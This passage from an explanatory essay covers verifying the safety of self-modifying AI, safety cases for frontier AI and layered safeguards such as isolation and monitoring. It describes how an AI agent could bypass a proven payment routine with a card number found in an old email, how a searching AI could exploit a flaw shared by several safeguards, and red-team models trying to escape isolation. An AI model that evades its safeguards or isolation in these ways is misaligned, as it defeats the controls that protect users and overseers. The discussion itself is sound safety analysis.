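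The paper is mainly about systems that rewrite themselves. No algorithm can always determine whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting safety can be certified only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and that such a system is no longer general. Using another AI as a supervisor doesn't help, because a supervisor able to check a general AI would also have to be general, and so would need its own supervisor.

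These results assume that the system may change itself in any way and that the verifier must always give an answer. Developers can drop both assumptions. They can require each new version to have a proof before it replaces the old one, and keep the old version if nobody finds a proof. They can also protect part of the system from changes, as when the travel agent gets a new language model but keeps its purchase routine.

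Gumbau Mezquita discusses shields and proof-carrying code, and argues that every such method gives up unrestricted self-modification, a limit on verification time, or an exact guarantee. That is a fair description of the tradeoff. Few users would mind that their AI travel agent can't rewrite its payment code. This restriction would matter more to a company whose AI is supposed to improve itself, because the company would have to reject every improvement that nobody could prove safe, while its competitors might not.

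### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for developers of the most capable AI systems to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a standard OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new abilities bring new complexity.

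According to a Chinese press report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines also require someone outside the training team to look for weaknesses in the argument and write a dissenting report. Any senior leader reviewing the case can veto the training run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority safety alert in time.

The travel agent could have a safety case too. Its main claim might be that the agent won't cause the user a serious financial loss, and the argument might rest on four further claims:

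- The purchase routine never spends more than £500. The evidence is a proof.
- The agent can't pay except through that routine. The evidence is an inspection of its passwords and network connections.
- The bank declines any further payment once the card has been charged £600 in a month. The evidence is the bank's terms and a test purchase.
- The user sees a message after every payment and can cancel the card. The evidence is a trial with real users.

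A program can check the proof, but people have to judge whether the other evidence is good enough and whether the four claims together support the main one. If the agent finds the user's card number in an old email and pays directly on a website, the second claim is false. The proof is still valid, but the safety case then depends on the bank and the user.

Proofs and safety cases can work together. Dalrymple and colleagues describe what they want as a safety case with quantitative guarantees, which could use tests, theory or both. A safety case can include a claim nobody knows how to formalise, such as "users notice the messages". But no mechanical check can catch a bad inference in it, so a persuasive writer could get a weak argument past tired reviewers.

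Safety cases often combine several safeguards, and they can badly underestimate the risk if they assume that the safeguards fail independently. If two safeguards each fail once in 100 attacks and the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 attacks. But if one attack in 200 exploits a flaw in a server that both use, both fail at least once in 200 attacks, or at least 50 times as often. An AI that searches for weaknesses might find such a shared flaw, so evidence about each safeguard separately isn't enough to show that the combination is safe.

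Developers currently rely on combinations of this kind. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company now trains its most capable models without live internet access and uses isolated environments, monitoring and evidence of how the models behave. OpenAI made many of these changes after a July incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and it takes that incident as a reason not to rely on isolation alone. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated environment.

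Proof could strengthen part of this arrangement. If engineers proved that the software isolating a model never opens a connection to the internet, the result would cover attacks that the testing teams hadn't thought of, provided the hardware worked as the proof assumed. OpenAI would still need other evidence before releasing the model to customers, because they want an agent that can use the internet.
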